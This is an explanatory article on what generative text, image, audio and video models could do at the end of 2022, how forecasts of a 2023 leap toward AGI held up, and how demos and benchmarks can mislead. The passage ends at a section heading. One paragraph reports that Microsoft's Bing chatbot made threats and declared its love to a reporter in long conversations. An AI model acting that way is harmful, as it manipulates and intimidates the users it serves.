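# The generative AI advances expected in 2023, and whether they signalled an imminent breakthrough toward artificial general intelligence

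## What could generative AI do at the end of 2022?

Generative artificial intelligence refers to computer systems, called generative models, that produce new text, images, sound or video resembling the examples they learned from. The research goes back decades, but most people first saw its results in 2022. DALL-E 2, an image generator from the American company OpenAI, appeared in April, its freely downloadable rival Stable Diffusion in August, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November. Around the turn of the year, many researchers, developers and forecasters expected further rapid gains in 2023, and some took those gains as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. AGI means, roughly, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but researchers disagree about which tasks count and how well a system would have to do them.

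Whether those expectations were reasonable depends partly on what generative AI could do at the end of 2022, and its abilities were uneven. Systems whose writing or pictures passed for human work in some tests failed in others at things a child can do.

### Text

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. A token is the unit of a model's input and output. It is usually a piece of a word, but developers can also use patches of an image or slices of a recording as tokens. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result.

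The model computes the probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions on real text with the token that actually came next, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Regularities that help with prediction end up in the parameters, in a form that is hard to interpret, without anyone entering grammar or facts by hand. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). GPT-3 is a transformer, a network design in which each token can draw on information from the others, so the model can link a pronoun to a name several paragraphs back.

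GPT-3 could do a surprising range of tasks with this one skill. A user could put a few worked examples of a task before a question, and the model would often continue the pattern correctly without further training. It could also write convincingly. Brown and colleagues asked groups of about 80 Americans to tell real news articles from ones a model had written from real headlines. People were right 52% of the time when the model was GPT-3, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 86% of the time when it was a deliberately bad model. These articles were about 200 words long, and a second test of GPT-3 with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%.

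GPT-3 did much worse at tasks that required exact answers. Given some examples first, it added two-digit numbers without a mistake, but it got only 9 to 10% of five-digit sums and subtractions right. It could almost never spell a word backwards, at least partly because it receives text as tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, and must learn separately which letters each token contains.

ChatGPT was a GPT-3 descendant with extra training in conversation. According to OpenAI (2022), human trainers first wrote sample dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from the model, OpenAI built a second model to predict those rankings, and the chatbot's parameters moved toward answers that scored well. The result was easier to use and somewhat harder to fool. Asked about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, ChatGPT pointed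 out that he had died in 1506, while its sibling InstructGPT wrote that he had come and was very excited to be there. (OpenAI picked that example itself, so it shows what the system could do on a good day.)

ChatGPT's typical failure was to state falsehoods confidently. OpenAI listed this first among the system's limitations, explaining that this kind of training had no source of truth to check answers against. Rankings reward the answer that people prefer, so they can favour a well-written wrong answer. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023), a January survey of the weaknesses, similarly complained that ChatGPT had no yardstick for accuracy. Rewording a question could also turn a refusal into a correct answer, so a single exchange was weak evidence of what the system could do.

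### Images

Most image generators of 2022 used diffusion. To train a diffusion model, developers gradually add random noise to real images until only static remains, and teach a network to remove the noise step by step. To make a new picture, the program starts from static and the network removes noise until an image appears. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) had shown that this method could produce high-quality images. Two years later, the public noticed that people could steer the process with a written sentence.

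DALL-E 2 generated images from captions in stages, as Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) describe in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. A network named CLIP had already learned to turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and its own caption got similar lists. Given a new caption, one model predicted the list for a matching picture, and a diffusion model turned that list into an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models then enlarged it to 1,024 by 1,024. The training data included roughly 650 million captioned images, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field.

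Stable Diffusion needed considerably less computation because it ran the noising and denoising on compressed pictures. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach and colleagues (2021) first compressed each picture with one network and expanded the result at the end. The reduction in computation is a large part of why hobbyists could soon run the program on a home computer.

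DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion could both depict a corgi's head as an exploding nebula, or a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but they had trouble with a red cube on a blue one. DALL-E 2 tended to swap the colours, and when Ramesh and colleagues asked it for a sign with the words "deep learning", the lettering was garbled. Hugging Face's overview page, *Stable Diffusion*, says the model can generate photo-realistic images from any text input. However, the card for the first version, *stable diffusion v1 1*, states that it falls short of perfect photorealism, cannot render legible text, and may get faces wrong.

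Two Harvard psychologists, Conwell and Ullman (2022), measured the weakness more carefully in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They wrote 75 prompts around 15 simple relations such as "in", "under" and "helping", collected 18 DALL-E 2 images for each prompt, and asked 169 people to mark the images that matched. On average people accepted 22% of the images, but the rate varied widely even for the same relation. It was 87% for "child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman concluded that DALL-E 2 succeeded where its training pictures had often shown the scene, and that it had no general grasp of the relation.

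That reading is plausible, but the evidence is weaker on why the grasp was missing. Ramesh and colleagues reported that GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI diffusion model without the CLIP stage, did better on the coloured cubes. They suspected that CLIP's list of numbers records which objects and colours are present but not which colour belongs to which object. If so, part of the failure came from one replaceable component, and it would have been rash to treat that part as a limit of generative models in general.

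### Sound and video

Generative AI was less advanced outside text and images. Computers had read text aloud in passable voices for years, but generated music and speech generated without a script were still limited to research samples. OpenAI's Jukebox, from 2020, produced recognisable songs with singing, but they lacked an overall structure, such as a repeating chorus. Google's AudioLM, from September 2022, could continue a few seconds of speech or piano in the same voice or style. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), published that October, included generative audio among its forecasts for the coming year.

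At the end of 2022, generative AI could produce silent video clips a few seconds long. Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Imagen Video, both announced that autumn, generated clips from a caption, but neither company opened its system to the public. The motion often looked believable for a moment before a limb or the background changed shape between frames.

Video lagged partly because even a short, low-resolution clip takes many tokens to represent. In an OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) converted video into tokens for a transformer. Sixteen frames of 64 by 64 pixels, well under a second of film at normal speed, came to 4,096 tokens, twice the 2,048 that GPT-3 could take in at once. A video model also has to keep the frames consistent with each other.

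The same study included an early multimodal model, meaning one model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data. The method was very simple. The researchers joined the tokens of a caption and the tokens of its image into one sequence and trained a transformer to predict the whole sequence. ChatGPT handled only text when it launched.

### Why more computation kept helping

The case for expecting more in 2023 rested on measured trends as well as demonstrations. Researchers score a language model's predictions by its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of widely different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the loss fell smoothly as size, data and computation grew together, a pattern known as a scaling law. Each doubling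 of the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, as long as there was enough data. GPT-3 then extended the computation trend a further hundredfold with only a slight departure from it, and Henighan and colleagues found curves of the same shape for images, video and combined text and images.

Research in 2022 also showed that developers had been using computation inefficiently. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that training data should grow in proportion to model size, whereas Kaplan's group had advised using most of any additional computation to make models larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU,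 a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) made of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two. So at the end of 2022, developers knew how to train better models even without more computation or new ideas.

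Scaling laws are curves fitted to measurements, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating them as universal theorems. It also notes that very large increases in computation may reduce loss only modestly. A more important caution for forecasting abilities is that loss is an average over all tokens, while people use models for particular tasks. In GPT-3's arithmetic tests, the second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of two-digit sums right and nearly everything harder wrong. The 175-billion-parameter version got every two-digit sum and 80% of three-digit sums right. The loss curve passes smoothly through both models, and no one could have predicted the arithmetic results from it.

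### A launch, a jump and a step toward AGI

Discussions of 2023 often conflated three claims: that a company would launch a product, that models' abilities would improve sharply, and that this improvement would bring AGI closer. The first can be checked against a release date. The second requires giving the same test to the older and newer models. The third requires an argument that the tested ability is relevant to general intelligence, which a demonstration reel does not provide.

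ChatGPT shows how far the first and the third can diverge. A prediction in October 2022 that a chatbot would soon reach a mass public would have come true within weeks, since more than a million people tried ChatGPT in its first few days. But according to OpenAI, the underlying model series had finished training in early 2022. A sceptical commentary republished in Communications of the ACM described ChatGPT as not particularly more intelligent or powerful than earlier versions of GPT-3. That may understate the effect of the conversational training, which did change how the system behaved, as the Columbus example suggests. Still, most of what amazed people in December had existed since the spring, and adding a chat window did not bring the model closer to AGI. The launch may have sped up later research by attracting money and rivals, but that effect would not depend on ChatGPT being more capable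 than its predecessor.

Henighan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on computer-generated mathematics problems, then tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but size made no difference between models that were equally good at problems like those they had trained on. The models were small by the standards of 2022 and the task was artificial, so the result doesn't show how GPT-3's successors would handle unfamiliar problems. It does mean that rising scores on familiar problems are weak evidence of the kind of generality AGI would require.

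## Who said a jump was coming in 2023, and on what grounds?

People who expected a jump in 2023 drew on published research, product announcements, statements by company leaders, and rumours. One way to judge each of these signals is to ask how likely it would have been if no jump were coming.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, posted on New Year's Eve that 2023 would make 2022 look like "a sleepy year" for AI progress and adoption. NAB Amplify, a site for the broadcasting industry, quoted him near the top of a round-up of forecasts. Brockman knew what OpenAI was developing, so his prediction may have been well informed. But the president of an AI company has reasons to make such a prediction in any year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had a 90% chance of posting it if OpenAI had a strong model and a 70% chance if it didn't. A reader who thought a strong model was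 50% likely should then raise that only to about 56%, even though Brockman probably knew whether OpenAI had one.

### Published research

A published result is better evidence, because other researchers can check the method and the result is hard to produce if the effect doesn't exist. At the end of 2022 the most relevant results were the scaling laws and Chinchilla, DeepMind's demonstration that a smaller model trained on more text could beat a much larger one. They were good grounds for expecting steady improvement, but not for predicting a particular ability or when a product would be released.

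The forecast closest to this research was also the least dramatic. In *What to Expect in 2023 in AI*, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) on 14 December 2022, the computer scientist Chris Manning expected developers to work hard on the quality of their training data. He also expected growth in sparse models and, more generally, new algorithms that would make larger scale affordable. A sparse language model typically uses only some of its parameters for each token, so developers can add parameters without a matching rise in computation.

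Manning forecast that known methods would keep working, and made no claim about AGI. His forecast proved fairly accurate. In February 2023 Meta described a 13-billion-parameter model that beat the much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks after training on about a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. In December the French company Mistral released Mixtral, a strong sparse model that has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token.

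His colleague Percy Liang expected better short videos, while Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering and medicine, expected a "shocking rollout" of immature AI, driven by an "over-zealous industry". Microsoft provided an example of such a rollout within two months. On 7 February 2023 it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and ten days later it limited conversations to five turns because in long ones the chatbot had made threats and declared its love to a New York Times reporter. The Stanford professors had no product to sell, but they did have some interest in the outcome, as Altman remarked that such a rollout would make his institute's mission more relevant.

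### Statements by company leaders

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made nearly the same prediction as Brockman. In Microsoft's *A conversation with Kevin Scott*, he said 2023 would be the AI community's most exciting year ever, having believed the same of 2022. The Decoder, a technology news site, asked in *Microsoft CTO Scott Stein predicts "most exciting" 2023 for AI* whether this was a hint about OpenAI's next language model. (The article got his name wrong.) Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so Scott was well placed to know what GPT-4 could do, but he also had a reason to talk up the year.

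Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more cautious at an investors' event in San Francisco. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both …* (Bove, 2023) dates the event to 12 January 2023. According to the transcript, StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), he would not say when GPT-4 was coming, only that OpenAI would release it once confident it could do so safely. He said people were "begging to be disappointed" because they expected AGI, and "We don't have an actual AGI." He also said that OpenAI and others would try to build video models, and that success might come soon or take a while. OpenAI first showed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 and opened it to customers that December.

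Altman's remark about AGI was better evidence than Brockman's post because he was describing a model that OpenAI already had, and anyone could check his claim once it came out. He had a reason to play the model down, since low expectations make a launch easier, but he was also speaking to investors at a time when, according to Bove, Microsoft was putting a reported $10 billion into OpenAI. Although he was modest about the model, he told the audience that the next few years would be golden ones for new companies, with more new value than at any time since the iPhone App Store opened.

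He was vaguer about when AGI would arrive, and nothing that happened in 2023 could have proved his predictions about it right or wrong. He expected a blurry, gradual transition and disagreement about when to declare that it had happened. He also thought the world was heading for "short timelines" and a "slow takeoff", meaning the transition would begin soon and take a long time.

The same month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's London laboratory DeepMind, told TIME that DeepMind was considering a "private beta", a trial for invited users, of its chatbot Sparrow sometime in 2023. DeepMind had introduced Sparrow in September 2022. According to The Decoder, Sparrow learned from human feedback, like ChatGPT, but ran on Chinchilla and could look things up through Google. Hassabis wanted more time to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources.

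Hassabis spent much of the interview warning against releasing AI quickly and repairing the damage later. He also said that the field might have to stop publishing its findings openly, because some people used the research without contributing to it. DeepMind was only considering a private beta, so it had not committed to a public launch, but readers could reasonably infer that it felt some pressure to answer ChatGPT.

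### The 100-trillion-parameter rumour

The most widely shared rumour about GPT-4 was a chart that showed GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, as a speck beside GPT-4, with 100 trillion. One post of 11 January 2023 said the new model would make ChatGPT look like a toy. Altman said no when his interviewer asked the next day whether such a chart was accurate. He also called the figures "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the chart on 20 January.

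Andrew Feldman, who ran the chip company Cerebras, was an early source for the number. In *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, a WIRED article of August 2021, he said that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, "from talking to OpenAI", and that it was several years away. He had a commercial interest in models of that size, since Cerebras was about to present hardware for models of up to 120 trillion parameters. Altman, an investor in Cerebras, later contradicted the figure, but people kept repeating it without Feldman's caveat about the date.

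The Chinchilla paper gave its readers grounds to doubt the chart's figure of 100 trillion parameters. By the paper's rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a conventional model of that size would need 2,000 trillion tokens, roughly 6,700 times what OpenAI had used for GPT-3. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, lists an unofficial estimate of 1.76 trillion parameters and quotes a report of 1 trillion from the news site Semafor. Even the higher number is less than 2% of the chart's figure.

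On 20 December 2022 the commentator Alberto Romero passed on another rumour, that OpenAI would release GPT-4 in 2023, and added that the company might already have finished training it (Romero (2022), in *Top 7 AI Predictions for 2023*). He was right on both counts. But the chart was presented more confidently than any of the other rumours, so a reader in January could not have used confidence to tell the accurate rumours from the false ones.

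### What became of the competitors' announcements

At the StrictlyVC event, the interviewer mentioned that Google had told employees its chatbot was too imperfect to release. Altman said he hoped people would hold Google to that comment when it launched something anyway. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, 25 days later. An advertisement showed Bard giving a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

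Systems from four other competitors followed within about three months: Gemini, a multimodal model from Google; Claude, from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees; Ernie Bot, from the Chinese search company Baidu; and LLaMA, a set of language models for researchers, from Meta. The first three were products or intended for products.

| System | Announced | When the public could use it | What changed in between |
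|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | September 2022; possible private beta mentioned in January 2023 | Never | Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in April 2023, and the new group built Gemini |
| Bard (Google) | 6 February 2023 | 21 March 2023, through a waiting list in the US and UK; 10 May without a waiting list in over 180 countries | Google tried Bard with selected testers, then replaced the underlying model by May |
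| Gemini (Google) | 10 May 2023, still in training | 6 December 2023 for the mid-sized version, inside Bard; 8 February 2024 for the largest | Google finished training and kept the largest version back for further safety tests |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 14 March 2023, for approved businesses | 11 July 2023 on Anthropic's own site, in the US and UK; earlier through some partners' apps | Anthropic moved to Claude 2 and raised the amount of text it accepts from about 9,000 to 100,000 tokens |
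| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 7 February 2023; demonstration on 16 March | 31 August 2023 | Baidu upgraded the model, and China's new rules for public generative AI came into force |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 24 February 2023, for approved researchers | 18 July 2023, as Llama 2; leaked copies from early March | Meta trained a new version on 40% more data, added chat models and allowed most commercial use |

Five of the six systems reached the public in some form within seven months of their announcement. The sixth, Sparrow, was never released, and its developer had said only that it was "considering" a release. In 2023, an announcement by a well-funded company was therefore good evidence that a launch would follow. It was weaker evidence of what the product would be, since Anthropic, Baidu and Meta had all moved on to newer versions by the time they opened their systems to the general public.

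The announcements were even weaker evidence of a jump in ability. Most of these companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI. GPT-4 stayed ahead of other publicly available models on most common benchmarks during 2023, and Google did not claim to have passed it until it announced Gemini in December. Counting that spring's six launches as separate signs of rapid progress would exaggerate the evidence, because several were responses to the success of ChatGPT.

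### How announcements mislead

A company can make an unreliable system look reliable by choosing which examples to publish. If every attempt had the 22% chance of success that Conwell and Ullman measured on average for DALL-E 2, someone who made ten images and published the best would have one that matched the prompt 92% of the time (1 − 0.78¹⁰). The real figure would be lower because success varied so much between prompts, but readers would still learn little about the nine unpublished images. Companies sometimes disclose the selection. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document, states that its examples are "cherry picked", though in this case they were chosen to illustrate dangers.

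A live demonstration has a similar weakness, even when nobody selects the results afterwards. Altman told StrictlyVC that the technology was "impressive but not robust", so it looks ready for use in a first demonstration but shows its weaknesses after a hundred tries. In March 2023 the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn watched OpenAI's researchers give GPT-4 a piece of the American tax code and a couple's circumstances. Within about a second it produced what looked like the right tax bill, but Kahn (2023) writes in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* that he could not go back and check the answer. Baidu avoided the risk of a live failure by showing recordings of Ernie Bot at its March event, and its shares fell by as much as 10% that day.

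Google's Gemini video of 6 December 2023 is the best-known case of an edited demonstration. In it, a person draws, moves objects and makes hand gestures while a voice seems to comment in real time. Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it had given the model still frames from the footage along with written prompts. In the video, the voice recognises a game of rock, paper, scissors without help, but Google's own account of the test shows that the developers had supplied pictures of all three gestures together and added the hint that it was a game.

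Google disclosed in a note under the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but not that there had been no spoken conversation. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what people could build with the model. The video was misleading about what Gemini could do in December 2023, but it was a fairly good guide to where the technology was going. A year later, ChatGPT subscribers could hold a spoken conversation about what their phone's camera was showing.

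Benchmark scores can also be misleading. Google advertised that Gemini Ultra, the largest version of its Gemini model, had scored 90.0% on the exam benchmark MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4. But Google had Gemini work through each question 32 times and took the most common answer when enough of the attempts agreed. GPT-4's score came from the usual method, in which the model is shown five worked examples and answers once. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% by that method, so which model ranked higher depended on the method used. Google's technical report gave these figures, but the headline comparison did not make the difference in method obvious.

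Outsiders may also lack the information they need to interpret a score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, the computation used, how the training data was assembled and the training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told Kahn that the main reason was competition, and that safety would become a stronger reason as models grew more capable. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, part of a survey of companies' transparency, recorded no new disclosure about how OpenAI had assembled the data.

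This matters for the question of a jump because a higher score can come from a better method, more computation, or contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data. OpenAI checked for contamination and, where removing familiar exam questions changed a score, reported the lower one. It also found that parts of one benchmark had accidentally been included in the training data, and left that benchmark out of its results. These were sensible precautions, but other researchers could not repeat the checks without the training data.

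### What insiders knew about GPT-4

Discounting what companies announce is also risky, because their staff see results months before anyone else. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month. When Brockman posted his prediction, OpenAI had had the model for at least four months, and it was already well ahead of ChatGPT, the system that amazed the public in December.

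Most of the improvement was probably visible by then. OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe told Kahn that the company spent about six months after the main training making GPT-4 safer and easier to use. But when OpenAI compared the model before and after training on human feedback, the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own program code with high accuracy, without using any of the run's partial results. Its researchers had trained much smaller models in the same way, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c to their losses. C is the amount of computation, a and b describe how quickly the loss falls as computation grows, and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove.

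OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's performance at something people care about more directly, writing short Python programs. It based the predictions on models that used at most a thousandth of the computation, left out the 15 hardest problems, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI reports that the predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

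Other abilities were harder to predict. The Hindsight Neglect test checks whether a model can judge a bet by its odds even when the outcome went against them. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The insiders had better grounds for their predictions than they revealed publicly, because they already had a much more capable language model. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. Microsoft confirmed the same day that its troubled Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4, so the immature rollout Russ Altman spoke of and the big year Brockman spoke of had involved the same model.

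None of this helped outsiders much at the time. OpenAI published its predictions only alongside the results, and Brockman's post looked like any other company's New Year message. A dated prediction with a number in it, published before the release, would have been far better evidence.

Insiders could also misjudge how people would react to a model. OpenAI's leaders had used ChatGPT's underlying technology for months, yet Altman told StrictlyVC that he had expected about a tenth of the users and a tenth of the hype it received. Altman was also the insider who spoke most plainly about AGI. OpenAI already had GPT-4 when he said that it did not have AGI.

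### Marcus's predictions of failure

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, knew several people who had tried GPT-4, all of them impressed, and he guaranteed that it would blow minds. But on Christmas Day 2022 he also made seven "dark predictions", based on a rumour that its design was essentially the same as GPT-3's (Marcus, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*). He had a stake in the debate, as a long-standing advocate of combining neural networks with explicit knowledge and tools for reasoning.

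Marcus expected GPT-4 to make foolish errors that were hard to anticipate and to state falsehoods fluently. OpenAI conceded in March that the model was still not fully reliable because it invented facts and made reasoning errors. But in OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding invented details to a text it had been given. A prediction that errors would remain "common" is hard to assess because it gives no number.

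Marcus was more precise about reasoning. He predicted that GPT-4 would solve many of the individual problems from earlier tests but still make mistakes, particularly in longer and more complex scenarios. The first half of this prediction soon came true. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model correctly answered 15 problems that Marcus had used to show GPT-3's errors. In one of them, GPT-3 had added "You are now dead" to a story about a thirsty person who drinks cranberry juice mixed with a little grape juice.

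Some readers of the post suspected that GPT-4 had seen the problems in training, since they had been on the internet for years. One commenter reworded a couple of them and GPT-4 did just as well, which is mildly reassuring, but the sample is very small. Another asked for the third letter of the third word in a sentence, and GPT-4 picked the wrong word.

The second half had support too. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, granted that GPT-4 was a very substantial improvement, but tested it on 21 varied reasoning problems and concluded that it was incapable of reasoning. Twenty-one problems chosen by one critic can't establish that, but they do show that GPT-4 made elementary mistakes despite its good exam scores. Developers have since made large gains on such problems with reasoning models, which learn through trial and reward to work at length before answering. OpenAI released the first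 widely used one in September 2024.

Marcus also predicted that programmers would not be able to reliably connect GPT-4's output to other software. OpenAI tried to solve this in June 2023 with a version trained to produce instructions in a fixed format. The prediction held for that version, because it followed complicated formats less than 40% of the time when OpenAI tested it in August 2024. But a newer model, with software that ruled out invalid output, scored 100% on the same test, so the weakness lasted about a year and a half after GPT-4's release.

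His remaining predictions for GPT-4 were safer. He wrote that it would not be AGI, drive a car or reliably share human values, and few informed people disagreed. Months earlier, Marcus had offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that he could find many reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that he declined because he also expected Marcus to find them. But he expected the next version of a model to fix most of the particular errors people had found in the last one, and the 15 problems are as consistent with that expectation as with Marcus's.

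The seventh prediction was that, in the long run, larger language models would be only part of a solution, and AGI would need more structured systems with explicit knowledge. Marcus judged at the start of 2025 that the predictions had "largely held true", with this one still pending (Marcus, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*). That is fair for the model he was writing about. But he had also reused the essay for GPT-5, changing the name, trimming a few lines and leaving nearly everything else as it was (Marcus, in *What to expect when you're expecting*). Predictions that transfer so easily to the next model are good for identifying persistent weaknesses, but they cannot measure how much the new model has improved.

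## How did generated images, speech and music become convincing?

Progress in image generation is easier to measure than the accuracy of predictions about the next language model, because people have given the same prompts to successive image generators since 2022. In June of that year, the blogger Scott Alexander chose five prompts, and DALL-E 2 got none of them right. Three years later, ChatGPT got all five right. Part of that improvement came from the mathematics of image generation, but much of the rest came from programs that interpreted prompts better and from fuller captions on the training pictures.

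### From noise to a picture

Three short formulas describe how a diffusion model works. The first adds noise to a training picture:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, written as a list of pixel values, ε is random noise, and x_t is the noisy picture at step t. As t rises, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the picture fades and the noise grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their settings, the formula multiplies the clean picture by about 0.95 at step 100, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000. The formula gives the noisy picture at any step directly, so the computer doesn't have to calculate the earlier steps during training.

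The second formula is the training target, a loss that the computer tries to make as small as possible:

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The term ε_θ(x_t, t) is the network's estimate of the noise, given the noisy picture x_t and the step number t. In each round of training, the computer takes a real picture, picks a random step, mixes in random noise and has the network estimate that noise. It then adjusts the network's parameters (θ) to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. To make a new picture, the program runs the steps in reverse. At each step, it subtracts a little of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

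This target is a simplification, because Ho and colleagues dropped the weights that the theory behind diffusion gives each step in the loss. They judged the results by FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, so lower is better. On a standard set of tiny photographs, the simplified target scored 3.17 and the theoretically correct one 13.51. The correct version was still better at assigning high probability to real pictures, which is the task the theory describes, but most of the information in that task turned out to be detail too fine for people to see. Without the weights, training focused less on removing the last traces of noise and more on the harder steps, where most of the picture is missing.

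Nothing so far tells the network what to draw. Developers therefore feed it the caption as an additional input, and the third formula strengthens the caption's influence. It comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, who tested it with simple labels such as a breed of dog:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t)

The letter c stands for the label or caption. During training, the program blanks it out at random, so one network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. When making a picture, the program runs the network both ways at every step and exaggerates the difference. If the network predicts 0.5 for a pixel with the caption and 0.3 without it, a guidance strength w of 2 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. At w = 0, the formula gives 0.5, the same as the prediction with the caption.

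In effect, guidance steers generation toward pictures whose captions a viewer could easily guess. An earlier method did this with a separate image classifier, which developers had to train on noisy pictures. The newer method needed only a small change to the training program. *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted it.

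Stronger guidance (a higher w) makes the pictures more alike, and very strong guidance also produces garish colours. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced Imagen, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) traced the garish colours to pixel values that strayed outside the range of real pictures, an error that grew as the program fed its own output back in. They solved most of the problem by squeezing the values back into range at every step, which let them use much stronger guidance.

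### Swapped colours, garbled signs and bad hands

The data-labelling company Surge AI asked DALL-E 2 for a red cat on top of a blue dog, beside a purple lake, with a black pig flying overhead. None of the pictures had a blue dog or a flying pig, only one had a red cat, and in two the cat was sitting on the pig. Most of the objects and colours were there, but they were combined incorrectly.

One likely cause is CLIP, the network that DALL-E 2 used to process its prompts. CLIP was trained to pick the right caption for a picture from a large batch, in which the wrong captions usually described entirely different scenes. Detecting a cat, a dog and a lake was nearly always enough to find the right one, so the training did little to make the network record which animal was red. Compressing a whole sentence into one list of numbers made the problem worse. Saharia and colleagues compared ways of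 passing the prompt to Imagen and found that pictures were more realistic and matched the prompt better when the image network received a separate list for each token instead of one averaged list.

A second cause was DALL-E 2's bias toward familiar arrangements. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut, which is more plausible. This fits Conwell and Ullman's finding that the program did best on scenes that appeared often in its training pictures. Guidance could not fix either problem, because it exaggerates whatever difference the caption makes, and it can't exaggerate a detail that the encoded caption doesn't record, such as who wears the lipstick.

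Image generators misspelled words on signs partly because their text encoders received tokens rather than individual letters, which also caused problems for GPT-3. The image network had to learn from pictures alone which letters make up a word. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that this contributed to DALL-E 2's garbled lettering. In December 2022, Google researchers tested the idea by training image generators with and without a text encoder that reads individual characters. The generators with one spelled better, and their accuracy on rare words was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of competing systems, which is good evidence that tokens were a large part of the problem.

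The explanation for badly drawn hands is less well tested. A spokesperson for Stability AI told BuzzFeed News in early 2023 that hands are smaller and less visible than faces in the training pictures. Fingers also bend and hide one another, and a network that has learned that a finger usually lies next to another finger can easily draw six. Viewers are also more likely to notice an extra finger than an extra leaf on a tree. In March 2023, version 5 of the image generator Midjourney drew noticeably better hands.

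### Larger text encoders, larger models and better captions

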